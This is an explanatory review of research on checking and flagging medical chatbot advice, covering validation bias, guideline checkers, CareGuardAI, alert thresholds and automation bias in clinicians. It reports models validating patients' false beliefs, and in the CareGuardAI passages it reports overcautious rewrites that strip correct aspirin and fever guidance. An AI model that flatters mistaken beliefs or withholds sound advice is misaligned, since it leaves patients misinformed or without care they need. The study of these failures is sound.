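Patients often include a mistaken belief in their question, and a chatbot can reinforce it without stating anything false. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, tested this with 15 standard cancer treatments and 15 alternative ones. In each set of five messages, the user either favored the treatment ("So I should get [X], that's safe right?") or opposed it. The researchers sent the messages either in one continuous conversation or separately.

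They tested 14 models between March and September 2025 and analyzed 1,272 conversations. Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated the answers as unsafe in 14.4% of conversations where the user's view conflicted with the evidence, compared with 5.1% where it agreed. The difference was clearest for alternative treatments:

| Treatment | User in favor | User against |
|---|---|---|
| **Alternative** | 15.4% | 1.6% |
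| **Standard** | 8.7% | 13.4% |

The difference for standard treatments could be due to chance. Safety also varied widely between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two others were unsafe in 0.8% of conversations, while Gemma 3 4B was unsafe in 35.6%. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

The overall figures probably exaggerate how often the models endorsed a patient's mistake. The last message in each conversation was a request for promotional blog text, and 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure involved such text. Writing an advertisement for a useless treatment is harmful, but it differs from telling a patient that the treatment works. GPT-5-mini's overall rating also matched the final human rating in only 73% of the 88 conversations used to test it.

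Kouzy and colleagues also cite a more direct test, *Cancer-Myth*, which put false assumptions into questions about cancer. No leading model corrected more than 43% of them. In the ChatGPT Health test, Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks from family or friends that played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, these remarks raised the share of responses with a changed recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all of these recommendations were still acceptable.

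Checking the medical claims in the question as well as those in the answer would help. The checker would then flag the false belief that spironolactone protects against excess potassium, and could require the answer to correct it. It would have to separate medical beliefs from facts about the patient. The cancer checker that Vladika and colleagues tested treats the whole question as evidence, so it could count a patient's mistake as support for the same mistake in the answer.

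### What high guideline scores leave untested

Current chatbots can follow guidelines closely. In May 2026, Liu, Liang and colleagues asked four chatbots for dietary advice for 36 simulated patients with cirrhosis, a severe scarring of the liver (*Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice*, 2026). Three clinicians scored each answer on seven guideline recommendations. ChatGPT averaged 7.00 out of 7, Claude 6.97, DeepSeek 6.94 and Qwen 6.44.

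Sixteen of the 17 answers with a major error concerned patients recovering from hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Guidelines advise these patients to eat 1.2 to 1.5 g of protein per kg of body weight a day, because too little can worsen muscle loss. Qwen made a major error in 11 of its 12 answers about these patients, mostly by setting the target too low or advising less protein if symptoms returned. It still averaged 5.36 out of 7 on those answers, because it got the other recommendations right. A guideline checker should be good at catching this kind of error, since the advice contradicts a specific number.

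We can learn much less from the study about the errors that guideline checkers miss. The prompt asked for daily protein intake, meal patterns and specific foods, which were also on the scoring list, so the chatbots were unlikely to omit them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably raised the scores. The clinicians could report potential harm only from advice that an answer gave, not from advice it left out. All the patients were stable, and each description included the relevant complication. A real patient might ask what to eat with cirrhosis without mentioning a recent episode of encephalopathy, so the chatbot would have to ask about it.

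## What should happen once a statement is flagged?

Suppose a better checker looked up the guideline's exceptions and flagged the advice to the man on spironolactone because a potassium-based salt substitute could be dangerous for him. The chatbot service could withhold the answer, rewrite the claim, show a warning, ask him for more information, or refer him to a clinician. The right choice depends mostly on who is reading and how likely the flag is to be correct.

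### Patients and clinicians need different responses

| Response | Patient at home | Clinician at work |
|---|---|---|
| **Withhold the answer** | Suits dangerous claims, if the message says where to get help | Rarely suits, because it hides information the clinician could judge |
| **Rewrite the claim** | Suits clear contradictions, such as a wrong threshold | Suits them too, if the original stays visible |
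| **Show a warning** | Weak alone, because most patients can't tell whether the flag is right | Usually best, with the guideline passage beside it |
| **Ask for more information** | Best when the advice depends on a drug, a pregnancy or a symptom | Useful when the record lacks the fact |
| **Refer to a clinician** | Best for high-risk claims that the system can't resolve | Suits questions outside the clinician's field |

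The man needs a corrected answer that tells him to get an urgent blood test. A warning that salt substitutes "may not suit people on certain drugs" would not help him, because he believes his drug protects him.

Withholding a flagged answer is safe only if the patient can get a better one elsewhere, and it removes many good answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained classifiers to detect invented names, dates and citations from a model's internal states as it writes. In a test on short factual questions, their software replaced an answer with an admission of ignorance as soon as a classifier rated any token too suspicious. Reducing wrong answers by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct ones.

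DIASENTINEL only annotates its diabetes reports because clinicians can weigh a warning themselves. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of warnings at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to review clinicians' notes and decisions, with a summary of the relevant guidelines in its prompt. It showed a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell that clinicians could open or ignore, or a red pop-up that they had to acknowledge.

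At first, about as many visits ended with an unresolved red alert (between 35% and 40%) among clinicians who saw the alerts as among those whose alerts Penda kept hidden. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its users and showed them their own figures, and the share fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group with hidden alerts. Clinicians with the tool also made 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physicians who reviewed the notes. OpenAI funded and helped to write the study.

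Referral can mean that a clinician approves the advice before the patient sees it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with a Google system that interviewed actors playing patients. The system drafted a diagnosis and plan, and a physician edited and approved them. Across 60 cases, this review took about 40% less physician time than full text consultations had in an earlier study. But the edits improved the diagnosis in only 6.7% of cases and made it worse in 21.7%.

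Possible emergencies can't wait for this kind of review. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes an appointment-booking agent that checks each message against fixed emergency patterns before it calls a language model. If a pattern matches, the agent immediately sends a prepared reply. It handled 144 of 150 safety tests correctly. The tests included requests for diagnoses and medical advice, which the agent refuses.

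### How likely must an error be?

Let p be the probability that a claim is wrong. If the service acts on the claim, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C(missed error). Acting is better when

p × C(missed error) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(missed error))

If missing an error is 50 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold is a 1 in 51 chance of error, or about 2%. A service using this threshold will accept up to 50 false alarms to catch one more error.

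Flags on individual claims can add up to a flag on most answers. On HealthBench answers from Llama 3.3-70B, the best classifier that Obeso and colleagues tested caught 71% of invented details while flagging 10% of the correct ones. Suppose a checker did equally well on 1,000 claims, of which 20 were wrong. It would flag about 14 wrong claims and 98 correct ones, or seven false alarms for each error caught, far fewer than the 50 the rule allows. Yet if each answer contained ten claims and the flags were independent, about 70% of answers would have at least one flag.

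A threshold of 2% can make the checker pointless. In the cardiology study, about 3.2% of the claims the checker accepted were wrong, so under the formula the service would act on every claim, whatever the verdict. At Penda, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits they reviewed where the final treatment alert was green, so a 2% threshold would have given almost every visit a red alert.

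The formula also assumes that readers act on every alert. Penda found that clinicians may start to ignore alerts that appear too often, and it stopped showing red for many gaps in the patient's history. If readers act on only a share r of correct warnings, each warning prevents only that share of the harm, and the threshold becomes

C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + r × C(missed error))

With r = 10% and the same cost ratio, it rises from 2% to about 17%.

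The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the service responds. A note beside a correct claim wastes a few seconds, while withholding a correct answer could delay treatment. If withholding a correct answer were a tenth as harmful as showing a wrong one, the threshold for withholding would be a 1 ÷ 11, or 9%, probability that the claim is wrong. A service could add a note above 2% and withhold the answer above 9%. Someone still has to decide how harmful each kind of error is relative to a false alarm, and a wrong dose should count as more harmful than a wrong date.

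### CareGuardAI's two risk scores

*CareGuardAI*, from April 2026, describes a system for patients that asks questions, rewrites answers and blocks those that still seem unsafe. It works in four steps:

1. **Screening:** Phi-3.5, a small language model, sorts the question into one of six risk categories, such as requests for a prescription, and looks for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy. If important details are missing, the system asks the patient multiple-choice questions.
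2. **Writing:** fixed rules turn the results into instructions, such as not to prescribe, and GPT-4o-mini writes the answer.
3. **Scoring:** Llama 3.1 8B gives the answer two risk scores from 1 to 5. The clinical safety score covers diagnoses, prescriptions and support for harmful actions. The hallucination score covers false facts and faulty reasoning.
4. **Decision:** the system releases the answer if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise GPT-4o-mini rewrites it using feedback from the scoring step, up to three times. If the answer still fails, the system blocks it and advises the patient to consult a professional.

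None of these steps uses a guideline, so the hallucination score depends on what Llama learned in training. The whole process takes 13.8 seconds on average.

The main results are the shares of answers that scored 2 or lower on both scales:

| Test set | GPT-4o-mini alone | CareGuardAI |
|---|---|---|
| **PatientSafeBench** (466 questions) | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| **MedSafetyBench** (450 questions) | 86.7% | 99.8% |
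| **MedHallu** (200 questions) | 60% | 99.5% |

These scores come from Llama, the same model that decides whether to release the answer. They show that the system can produce answers that pass Llama's check, not that those answers are safe or true. Llama is also mediocre at detecting hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.77 on MedHallu, so it could easily have missed errors in the 99.5% of answers that passed.

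The safety score barely varied. Its average on MedHallu was 2.02 and 199 of the 200 answers scored 2 or lower, so practically every answer that passed must have scored exactly 2. The score therefore couldn't separate good answers from mediocre ones, and a slightly stricter judge might have blocked nearly all the answers.

The researchers also removed parts of the system and repeated the MedHallu test:

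| Version | Passed both scores | Rewritten | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full system** | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **Without the safety score** | 98.0% | 60.5% | 0.5% |
| **Without the hallucination score** | 58.0% | 18.5% | 1.0% |
| **Without screening** | 39.0% | 0% | 61.0% |

They conclude that every part matters, but their results are hard to reconcile with the system's design. The full system rewrote only one of the 200 answers, so rewriting can't explain its high pass rate. Removing the hallucination score should have affected only the few answers it had rejected, yet the pass rate fell by more than 40 percentage points. The version without screening blocked 61% of answers and rewrote none, so it seems to have lost the rewriting loop as well.

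A separate measure gives somewhat better evidence for the screening step. On PatientSafeBench, the screening step's instructions reduced the share of answers with unsafe advice from 19.7% to 2.8%. But this measure counts diagnosing and prescribing as unsafe, so an answer can score better by saying less.

### How rewriting damages correct answers

Suppose a chatbot correctly says that high blood pressure starts at 130/80 under the 2025 US guideline. The search returns only the passage on stage 2, which starts at 140/90, and the checker wrongly flags the claim. The chatbot then changes the number to 140/90. The checker compares it with the same passage, accepts it, and ends the loop, so the system records the new error as a successful correction.

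In the cardiology study, such mistakes turned 15 of 75 correct claims into errors. Masimov and colleagues found that the loop ended with no remaining objections in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the search settings, but this doesn't show that the final answers were correct. A second opinion before each rewrite could prevent some new errors, since GPT-5.4 would not have flagged 20 of the 44 claims that became wrong through rewriting.

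Every round of checking can raise new false alarms. Repeated checks also tend to make advice vaguer, because a less specific claim is harder to contradict. Sometimes this is an improvement, as when "you should have renal denervation" becomes "renal denervation may be reasonable for some patients". But in the cardiology study, 11 of the 18 distinct claims that were supported by a source other than the guideline also ended up weaker.

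In an example from *CareGuardAI*, a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. GPT-4o-mini tells her to consult her doctor. It adds that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure, but that regular or high doses are usually inadvisable. *CareGuardAI* classes this answer as unsafe prescribing, although it cites US guidance that recommends low-dose aspirin for women at high risk. The CareGuardAI system tells her only that aspirin is sometimes used, can pose risks, and is a matter for her doctor or midwife.

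In another example, a parent asks what to give a child with a fever of 101. The researchers supplied a dangerous draft with fixed doses of two drugs. The rewrite removes the doses and explains that the right treatment depends on age and weight, but it doesn't ask for either or list symptoms that need urgent care. The researchers acknowledge that the system may send too many low-risk patients to a doctor.

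A reply with no medical content will always pass a claim check. *VeriSim* (2026) uses this in a simulated patient for testing medical AI. If the simulated patient keeps inventing symptoms after two attempts at correction, the software replaces its reply with a remark such as "I'm not sure". Only 3% of flagged claims reached this stage. The same fallback would be dangerous for a real patient who needed to be told to go to the emergency department. A service should therefore check that a rewrite keeps necessary advice and that its remaining claims are true.

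### Calls, seconds and staged checks

Checking and correcting an answer cost less than two cents in the cardiology study, so time is often the bigger problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) notes that every extra claim needs its own search and verdict. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) found that VeriScore needed 14 calls to split an average answer of 14 sentences into 23 claims, then 23 searches and 23 verdicts. These 60 calls took about 100 seconds.

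Running the calls in parallel doesn't reduce their cost, but it can save most of the time. If all the calls in each stage ran at once and each took 1.7 seconds, splitting, searching and judging would take about five seconds. But call times vary, and each stage takes as long as its slowest call. In the tests by Hasan and colleagues, 10% of requests took longer than 4.2 seconds. At that rate, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent parallel calls will take that long. Penda also found that its tool slowed down dramatically as the number of simultaneous calls grew.

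A single call can instead check every claim. Rajendhran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this, which made checking 6.6 times as fast. But the model reproduced only 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict. It gave a different verdict on 17.6% and missed 15%.

Measured times vary widely with the task:

| Source | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| **Rajendhran and colleagues** | Checking an answer claim by claim | About 100 seconds |
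| **Rajendhran and colleagues** | Checking all claims in one call | About 15 seconds |
| ***CareGuardAI*** | Screening, writing and scoring an answer | 13.8 seconds on average |
| **Korom and colleagues** | Reviewing a clinician's entry | Under 3 seconds on average |
| **Hasan and colleagues** | Replying to a message about appointments | 2.2 seconds (median), over 8.7 seconds for 1% |

The two fastest systems don't split an answer into claims or search a guideline for each one.

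Staged checking can reduce the number of expensive calls. The classifiers that Obeso and colleagues built add almost no time, so a service could use one to choose which claims deserve a full check. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and that the full checker catches 50% of wrong claims and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones. If the two stages make independent mistakes, the results are:

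| | Full checks | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full check on every claim** | 1,000 | 10 | about 20 |
| **Classifier first, then full check** | about 112 | about 7 | about 2 |

The staged version needs about a ninth of the full checks and raises far fewer false alarms, but it catches three fewer errors. The classifier may also do worse on guideline departures than on invented details. For example, "You should have renal denervation" contains no invented name or date, so the classifier could miss it. A safer design would send every dose, drug exclusion and recommendation grade to the full check and use the classifier only for other claims. Human reviewers could then focus on claims where two checkers disagree.

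### Checking text that is already on the screen

Most chatbots display text as they write it, so a patient may read a wrong dose before the checker has processed the whole sentence. Checking each word as it appears doesn't solve this, because fragments can be misleading. "Potassium-based salt substitutes are safe" looks wrong until the sentence continues "only if you have no kidney disease and take none of these drugs".

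In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) hold back each short piece of text until a small model has checked it, while the chatbot writes the next piece. They replayed answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. The checks added 576 milliseconds if the chatbot stopped writing during each one, but only 36 if it kept writing at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because each piece took longer to write than to check.

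SentGuard looks for harmful content, such as instructions for crimes, and can do this without a search. A guideline check that took five seconds per sentence would fall far behind the chatbot's writing. If the service checked several sentences at once, each would appear about five seconds late. If it checked them one by one, the tenth would appear after about 50 seconds.

Harmful content can also usually be detected early in an answer. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that performed about as well as a check of the full answer after processing 18% of the tokens on average. But a medical answer can be accurate until a wrong dose in its last sentence, or omit a warning that should have come at the end. A service could show low-risk background information immediately and hold back doses, treatment advice and statements about urgency until it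 has checked the complete answer.

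## Do people judge medical answers better when they see the checks?

A service can show readers its checks instead of withholding or rewriting claims, for example by listing each claim with its verdict and the guideline passage behind it. To test whether this helps, studies measure three outcomes: trust (how reliable people say an answer is), acceptance (whether they follow it) and correctness (whether their final decision is right). Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarizes a review of 45 studies of clinicians' attitudes, acceptance and performance. Explanations could increase clinicians' trust, but could also lead them to trust wrong recommendations too much.

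If showing the checks made doctors accept every recommendation, their decisions would improve when the chatbot was right and get worse when it was wrong. Researchers therefore have to include some wrong answers, and report the results for those separately, to find out whether the checks help people judge answers better.

### Trust more than doubled in an oncology trial

*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of claim-by-claim checking with 356 clinicians. The checks split each cancer treatment recommendation into claims and linked them to the source guidelines. The clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings, or 21 each on average. The share who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%.

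The researchers also report the effect as Cohen's d:

d = (average rating with the checks − average rating without them) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

The effect size d was 0.94 here. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating with the checks would be higher than one without them about 75% of the time. More traditional ways of explaining a recommendation had effect sizes of 0.25 to 0.50, which correspond to about 57% to 64%.

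The trial's abstract includes no data on treatment decisions, and we can't tell from it whether any of the recommendations were wrong. If all of them were right, we can't learn from the trial whether the clinicians would have noticed an error. If some were wrong, we would need to know whether trust in those rose too. This matters because the similar cancer checker that Vladika and colleagues tested missed about half of the wrong claims on new questions. But 26.9% may have been too little trust to begin with. If nine in ten recommendations were right, clinicians who trusted only a quarter of them would be dismissing a lot of good advice.

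Carl, Hetz and colleagues compared a urology chatbot, UroBot, with ChatGPT in *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026). UroBot retrieves guideline passages before it answers, and shows references and previews of the source text. Thirty urologists assessed both chatbots in a randomized study of ten cancer cases:

| | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
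| **Correct recommendations** | 73% | 50% |
| **Source attribution** | 74% | 30% |
| **Verifiable sources** | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also preferred UroBot when asked about trust, but its sources may not be the reason, since its recommendations were better too. A cleaner test would compare trust in the same answers with and without sources. It would also report trust separately for wrong recommendations, which made up about one in four of UroBot's.

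People can also trust a check they don't understand. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians rated a prediction model as more reliable after reading about its quality, but most couldn't describe how it had been validated.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measured decisions instead of trust. In mid-2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI worked through six written cases. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

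The group with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time in the group with flawed advice and 90.5% in the other group. Because the advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, the effect on those cases was probably larger than these averages. If the other three cases were unaffected and all six were equally difficult, first-choice accuracy on the cases with errors would have been about 62% (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

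Those physicians were not shown sources for the recommendations. In the August 2026 study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested what happens when physicians can see them. They built CORA, a system that retrieves and cites dermatology texts, using the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and could then change their own answer.

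Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The results look less reassuring when split by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| **CORA right, physician wrong at first:** switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
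| **CORA wrong, physician right at first:** kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A guideline checker could easily produce such a citation, for example by placing the passage on stage 2 high blood pressure beside the wrong claim that high blood pressure starts at 140/90.

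The study can't show that the citations caused the change of mind, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who found a wrong answer persuasive might have been more inclined to see support for it in the citations. The second row of the table also covers only 48 decisions.

Average accuracy can hide this problem because physicians can score well by copying a good system. On the 192 questions that three physicians each reviewed, CORA was right about 87.5% of the time (0.802 × 92.9% + 0.198 × 65.8%). A physician who copied every answer would probably have scored higher than the physicians' average, but would also have repeated all of CORA's errors.

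Experience seems to help somewhat when AI advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The format of an explanation also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment with 101 US radiologists in which step-by-step reasoning helped the most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

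### When no flag looks like approval

A checker that misses many errors can do harm if readers take the absence of a flag as a sign that a claim is right. Let s be the checker's sensitivity, c the share of wrong claims that readers would catch without it, and u the share they catch among wrong claims it hasn't flagged. If readers act on every flag, the checker reduces the number of missed errors only when

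(1 − s) × (1 − u) < 1 − c

Suppose doctors would catch 60% of errors unaided and the checker catches 39%, as we estimated for the cardiology checker. The doctors then have to catch at least 34% of the errors it doesn't flag, or they will miss more errors than before. A checker that caught 75% would help even if the doctors stopped looking for errors, because they would catch only 60% without it. The risk of missing more errors is therefore greatest when the checker is weak and the reader would have been careful without it.

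Seeing the checks may reduce vigilance less in patients, since many can't spot medical errors anyway. But a patient who would otherwise have called a doctor might act on an answer because it had no flags. In the formula, calling the doctor counts as a way of catching the error.

No published trial appears to have directly tested whether people judge a medical chatbot's answers better when they see the checks. The closest evidence is a 2017 experiment with older prescribing software, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%. But when the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no alert system. Most of the missed errors were serious, and some were potentially lethal. *HALT* (2026), which describes a newer hallucination detector, warns against using it where people might read a low hallucination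 score as a guarantee.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more informative signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each case. Three models from different families produced the ratings. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their reasoning than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

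This is encouraging evidence that a visible check can improve decisions as well as trust. But the design doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, and the abstract gives no results for cases where the light was wrong. A useful follow-up would show some physicians wrong advice with a green light and others the same advice with no light.

### What patients make of explanations and sources

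Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI that was right about ten of them. Some saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points:

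| Help shown | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction only** | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| **Heat map** | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| **Similar images** | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| **Written explanation** | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. By these figures, they would help more on average than the prediction alone unless the AI was wrong more than about 42% of the time. That average gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm about a mole. People also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

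In a separate test, 153 primary care physicians benefited from the AI even when it was wrong. But their task was much harder, and without help their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. They rarely had a right answer to give up, so the result is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that written explanations also didn't make the physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did, but brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

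When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own decision. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* mentions one remedy, making users commit to an initial view first. This may help, but the physicians in the CORA study had done that and still abandoned right answers.

We know much less about how patients read guideline verdicts and citations. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which citations increased non-experts' trust even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. Fact-checking labels may not prevent this misplaced trust. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review, cites evidence that people can become worse at telling true claims from false ones after a language model helps them check facts. None of these studies tested whether patients understand that "supported" means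 a guideline agrees with a claim, not that the advice suits them.

### Does a true-or-false verdict fit a medical question?

Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decide less, communicate more* that seeing the checks often doesn't help people judge medical answers better. They asked five clinical experts to check health claims from Reddit against summaries of randomized trials. A search system supplied ten summaries per claim. In the final round, all five experts assessed the same five claims, and in 20 of the 25 assessments they judged none of the summaries relevant.

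Some claims were too vague to check. One person with cystic fibrosis had read that pineapple juice was good for sinus problems, but the post didn't say how quickly it should work. Other claims contained a doubtful assumption. A person with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) asked about herbs that "regulate" the menstrual cycle because their medication seemed to stop working late in each cycle. The experts rejected the idea that the cycle affected the medication, but disagreed about whether to count this against the claim about herbs. The person also wanted the medication to work, and a verdict of "true" wouldn't have addressed that.

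The experts sometimes disagreed about how serious an inaccuracy was, even when their written explanations were similar. Joseph and colleagues therefore propose a system that asks what the patient means, looks for a related question that the evidence can answer, and says so if there isn't one. They didn't build or test it, and they acknowledge it could be slow.

Joseph and colleagues' evidence against verdicts is weaker than it appears. Their experts' kappa for the overall verdict was only 0.12, but the experts gave most claims the same label, which lowers kappa even when people often agree. The published counts imply that two experts judging the same claim agreed at least 68% of the time. The experiment also used only randomized trials as evidence. As Joseph and colleagues point out, a randomized trial of smoking would be unethical, yet a guideline can still advise against smoking. A guideline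 checker could therefore settle some claims that their experts could not.

There are also good reasons to give verdicts. Some questions have a definite answer, such as whether the 2025 US guideline puts the start of high blood pressure at 130/80, and a patient shouldn't have to work it out from a table. A patient with emergency symptoms needs an instruction, not a range of expert perspectives. Verdicts are easier to audit than conversations because researchers can count how many are wrong. In the melanoma study, when the AI was wrong, a bare prediction misled people less than a persuasive explanation did.

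A verdict can be clear without going beyond the evidence the checker found. "The 2025 US guideline contradicts this" is more informative than "false", and marking a claim "no passage found" is more honest than leaving it unmarked. For the man on spironolactone, a useful reply would say that the guideline recommends potassium-based salt substitutes for many people but not for him, which "true" or "false" alone would leave out.

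## How are medical chatbots monitored in actual use?

Few services with real users publish measured error rates. The best evidence comes from clinics and small chat services where doctors read the model's output, either during the conversation or months later. The companies that run the most popular chatbots mostly publish statements about their own monitoring, which outsiders can't check.

### Errors in 16 Kenyan clinics

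Before Penda Health introduced its colored alerts, its clinicians in Kenya used an earlier version of AI Consult that gave advice when they clicked a button. It ran on GPT-4o and had no Kenyan guidelines to consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 of its responses from July to September 2024. The physicians found invented or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of them (3.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 4.5%). The researchers sorted these hallucinations by cause, using the reviewers' comments:

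| Cause | Responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Misread abbreviation or drug name** | 14 | The tool read "FGC" (fair general condition) as "female genital circumcision" |
| **Conflict with the clinician's notes** | 8 | It reported no signs of dehydration when the notes didn't mention hydration |
| **Misinterpreted measurement** | 8 | It flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% in Nairobi as abnormal |
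| **Unclear from the comments** | 20 | |

Oxygen saturation is the share of the blood's hemoglobin that carries oxygen. Healthy people in Nairobi tend to have a slightly lower saturation than people on the coast, because the city is about 1,800 meters above sea level and the air is thinner. A guideline checker with a sea-level threshold would have accepted the tool's mistake, and might have flagged a correct statement that 95% was normal. The checker would need the clinic's altitude and a guideline that takes it into account. A country label wouldn't be enough, because Kenya also has cities at sea level.

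Checkers can also wrongly reject advice that follows local guidelines. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies in India. The language-model judge used to check its answers at first agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time, partly because it marked advice from Indian guidelines as wrong. It also penalized honest "I don't know" answers and rewarded fluent claims that had no support. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers gave the judge the retrieved guideline passages and told it to check each claim against them instead of relying on its own knowledge.

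At Penda, the reviewers judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 responses fully or mostly followed local guidelines. They also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), most often an inappropriate drug or the omission of a critical diagnosis. Only 14 responses were not judged to follow the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful responses were. This is some of the clearest evidence from real consultations that advice can follow a guideline and still endanger a patient.

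The 115 cases should be interpreted with some caution. Reviewers classed 37 as major safety concerns, but a single reviewer was responsible for 10 of those. When the researchers audited the major cases, they found that many were matters of judgment. In most, the tool had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, rather than introducing a new mistake. Harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final notes of 67 patients, though some of it may have been there before the clinician clicked the button. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

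### Did patients do better?

Fewer errors in medical notes don't necessarily mean healthier patients. In the earlier comparison of 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics, clinicians with the later version of AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, according to OpenAI, which took part in the study. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients benefited. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not physicians, to work with or without the tool. This version ran automatically, and its instructions were meant to keep it in line with Kenyan national guidelines.

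The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other.

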